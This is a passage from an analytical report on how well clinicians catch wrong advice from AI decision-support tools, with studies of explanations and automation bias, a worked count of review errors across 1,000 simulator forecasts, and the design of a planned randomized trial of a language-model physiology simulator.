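Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, shows what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. It describes the program, not what would have happened to the patient. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, compared it with an explanation that highlights the features behind the AI's assessment. Their participants were seven therapists and ten laypeople, who assessed how well stroke survivors moved.

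When the AI was wrong, performance fell for everyone, but less with counterfactual explanations. Lee and Chew report the falls in F1 points:

| Group | Highlighted features | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

With seven therapists, a few unusual people could account for much of the difference. The result still matters for simulators because a clinician can produce this kind of explanation on demand by editing an input and rerunning the forecast. It is the most direct evidence that input edits might help clinicians notice a bad output. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the benefit also required more mental effort. Clinicians have little of that to spare at a bedside. The therapists could also check the AI's assessment against the movement itself, whereas a clinician can't check a forecast against the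 next six hours until they have passed.

Prose explanations from language models can help too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning diagnosed radiology cases about 12 percentage points more accurately than physicians with no AI. The gain was 5 points with the model's standard output and 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses. These figures average over right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether step-by-step reasoning helped physicians reject errors. It may only have made them more willing to accept the model's advice, which would raise accuracy when the advice was right but make wrong advice more dangerous.

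The timing of an AI's explanations may matter as much as their content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gave reasons against its own advice when a user's trust reached 8 out of 10, which reduced overreliance in almost all settings. When trust was low, it gave reasons for its advice, which made users less likely to reject good advice. A simulator that always shows a confident rationale gives clinicians reasons to accept its advice even when their trust is already high. To adjust its explanations to their trust, it would need to keep asking clinicians how much they trusted it.

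### Why the results differ

Clinicians seem most likely to catch wrong AI advice when the error is obvious. A tenfold overdose looks wrong to any intensive-care physician, while a mammogram rating that is off by one category may look reasonable. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, where many of them would have had little basis for an independent opinion.

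Expertise usually helps, as the mammogram and stroke studies found. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-imaging decisions with 20 residents and also found much lower odds of automation bias in those with more training, but the sample was too small for a precise estimate. In the mock intensive care unit, senior physicians stopped only slightly more unsafe advice than junior ones (83% against 79%, a difference that could be due to chance). The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. Easy access to a senior colleague may therefore protect patients as well as experience does, provided that one is available, even at night.

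A clinician who makes a judgment before seeing the advice has something to compare it with. Festor and colleagues had every physician do this, so their results do not show how much it helped. The general practice study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead gave physicians suggestions while they were still forming hypotheses, and it reports signs of overreliance. For the man with pneumonia, the clinician could write down the blood pressure expected at 20:00 before opening the forecast, which would take a few seconds, but nobody could do this for every variable.

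The effect of time pressure is largely unknown. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, those in the eye-tracking study took 5.4 minutes, and the 86 doctors in the computer experiment took about 80 seconds. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because their tasks differed in many other ways, and none of them assigned clinicians to different time limits.

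In all these experiments, the AI advice was also wrong far more often than it would be in a usable product. Between 30 and 50% of the advice was wrong in the Pakistan trials, the respiratory study, the main part of the mammogram study and the mock intensive care unit. Clinicians who meet a serious error once a week may check less carefully than participants who meet one every few minutes.

### What review does to 1,000 forecasts

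Clinicians override some good forecasts as well as catching wrong ones, so both rates matter. Suppose 10% of a simulator's forecasts are seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those and wrongly override 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 forecasts, they would catch 60 of the 100 wrong ones, miss the other 40, and override 45 of the 900 good ones.

| Situation (1,000 forecasts) | Errors caught | Errors passed | Good forecasts overridden |
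|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, no review | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% wrong, reviewers as above | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 2% wrong, same reviewers | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| 10% wrong, rates from the mock intensive care unit | 83 | 17 | 261 |

If overriding a good forecast does as much harm as missing a bad one, review lowers the number of harmful results from 100 to 85. That is a small reduction for the work of reading 1,000 forecasts, and it assumes that clinicians replace every bad forecast they catch with a better one.

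Improving the simulator makes the same reviewers less useful. With 2% of forecasts wrong, they catch 12 errors and override 49 good forecasts, so review is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a needless override. That may well be the case, since a missed collapse in blood pressure can be fatal, while a needless override may require only a second look. But developers should estimate both harms before relying on human review as a safeguard.

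The last row uses the 83% and 29% from Festor and colleagues. It is a warning rather than a prediction, since many of their physicians had defensible reasons for stopping safe advice. Still, highly vigilant clinicians can reject so much advice that they get little benefit from a good simulator.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Clinicians can check a proposed diagnosis against a written case that contains the information a good physician needs, and they can reread a mammogram. They cannot check a simulator's forecast in the same way, because a patient's chart at 14:00 does not contain his blood pressure at 20:00. They can catch a forecast that contradicts the chart or is physiologically impossible, but a plausible forecast that turns out wrong looks the same beforehand as one that turns out right.

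Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong forecasts have a visible fault, such as a stale reading, and that reviewers catch 80% of those, or 32. They cannot distinguish the other 60 from good forecasts, so they override 5% of them, or 3. That leaves 65 missed errors and 45 overridden good forecasts, or 110 errors in total. By the simple count, review would now do slightly more harm than good. The real proportion of wrong forecasts with visible faults is unknown, and it would be one of the most useful things for a developer to measure.

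The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify independently. If this also holds for forecasts, clinicians will rely on a simulator most when they are least able to catch its errors.

A dose recommendation for sepsis is just two numbers, whereas a simulation has dozens of curves, and a clinician may need to reject only one of them.

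Forecasts are easier to check than diagnoses because clinicians can soon compare them with what happens to the patient. A clinician could compare the first simulated half hour with the monitor at 14:30 and discard a run that is already wrong. However, a simulator that mostly repeats the last value will look accurate at first. Like the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study, this early accuracy could build trust just before the forecasts become unreliable.

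Treatment also makes it harder to check a forecast against the outcome. If a forecast blood pressure of 55 mmHg prompts the clinician to start norepinephrine and the pressure then stays at 68, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened without the drug. A clinician who learns from such cases could come to distrust a simulator because the treatment it prompted prevented the drop it forecast.

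In tests on past patients, researchers could plant faults that clinicians can see, such as an old cuff reading, and faults they can't, such as a response to fluid that the simulator learned wrongly. Half of the clinicians could write down their own forecast before seeing the simulator's.

### The planned trial

As of early December 2026, the randomized trial that Chang and colleagues were planning appears to have no public registration or results, and no trial of any other language-model physiology simulator seems to have begun.

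The plan is to randomize patients, not physicians, to care with or without the simulator. If the same physicians treat both groups, what they learn from the simulator could change how they treat the comparison group, and the trial would then underestimate the simulator's effect. Randomizing whole units would reduce this problem but require more patients.

Even the simpler design would have to be large. If 42% of patients die with standard care and the simulator lowers this to 38%, a trial with the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 2,350 patients in each group. Length of stay might show a difference sooner, but it is harder to interpret because patients who die early also have short stays.

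A simulator that performed well on old records would still need such a trial. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data and then worsened outcomes in real use. If the simulator also worsened outcomes, survival figures alone would not be enough to tell whether its forecasts were bad or physicians had overridden good ones. The trial would therefore have to record what each physician expected before seeing the forecast, what the simulator showed, and what treatment the patient then received.
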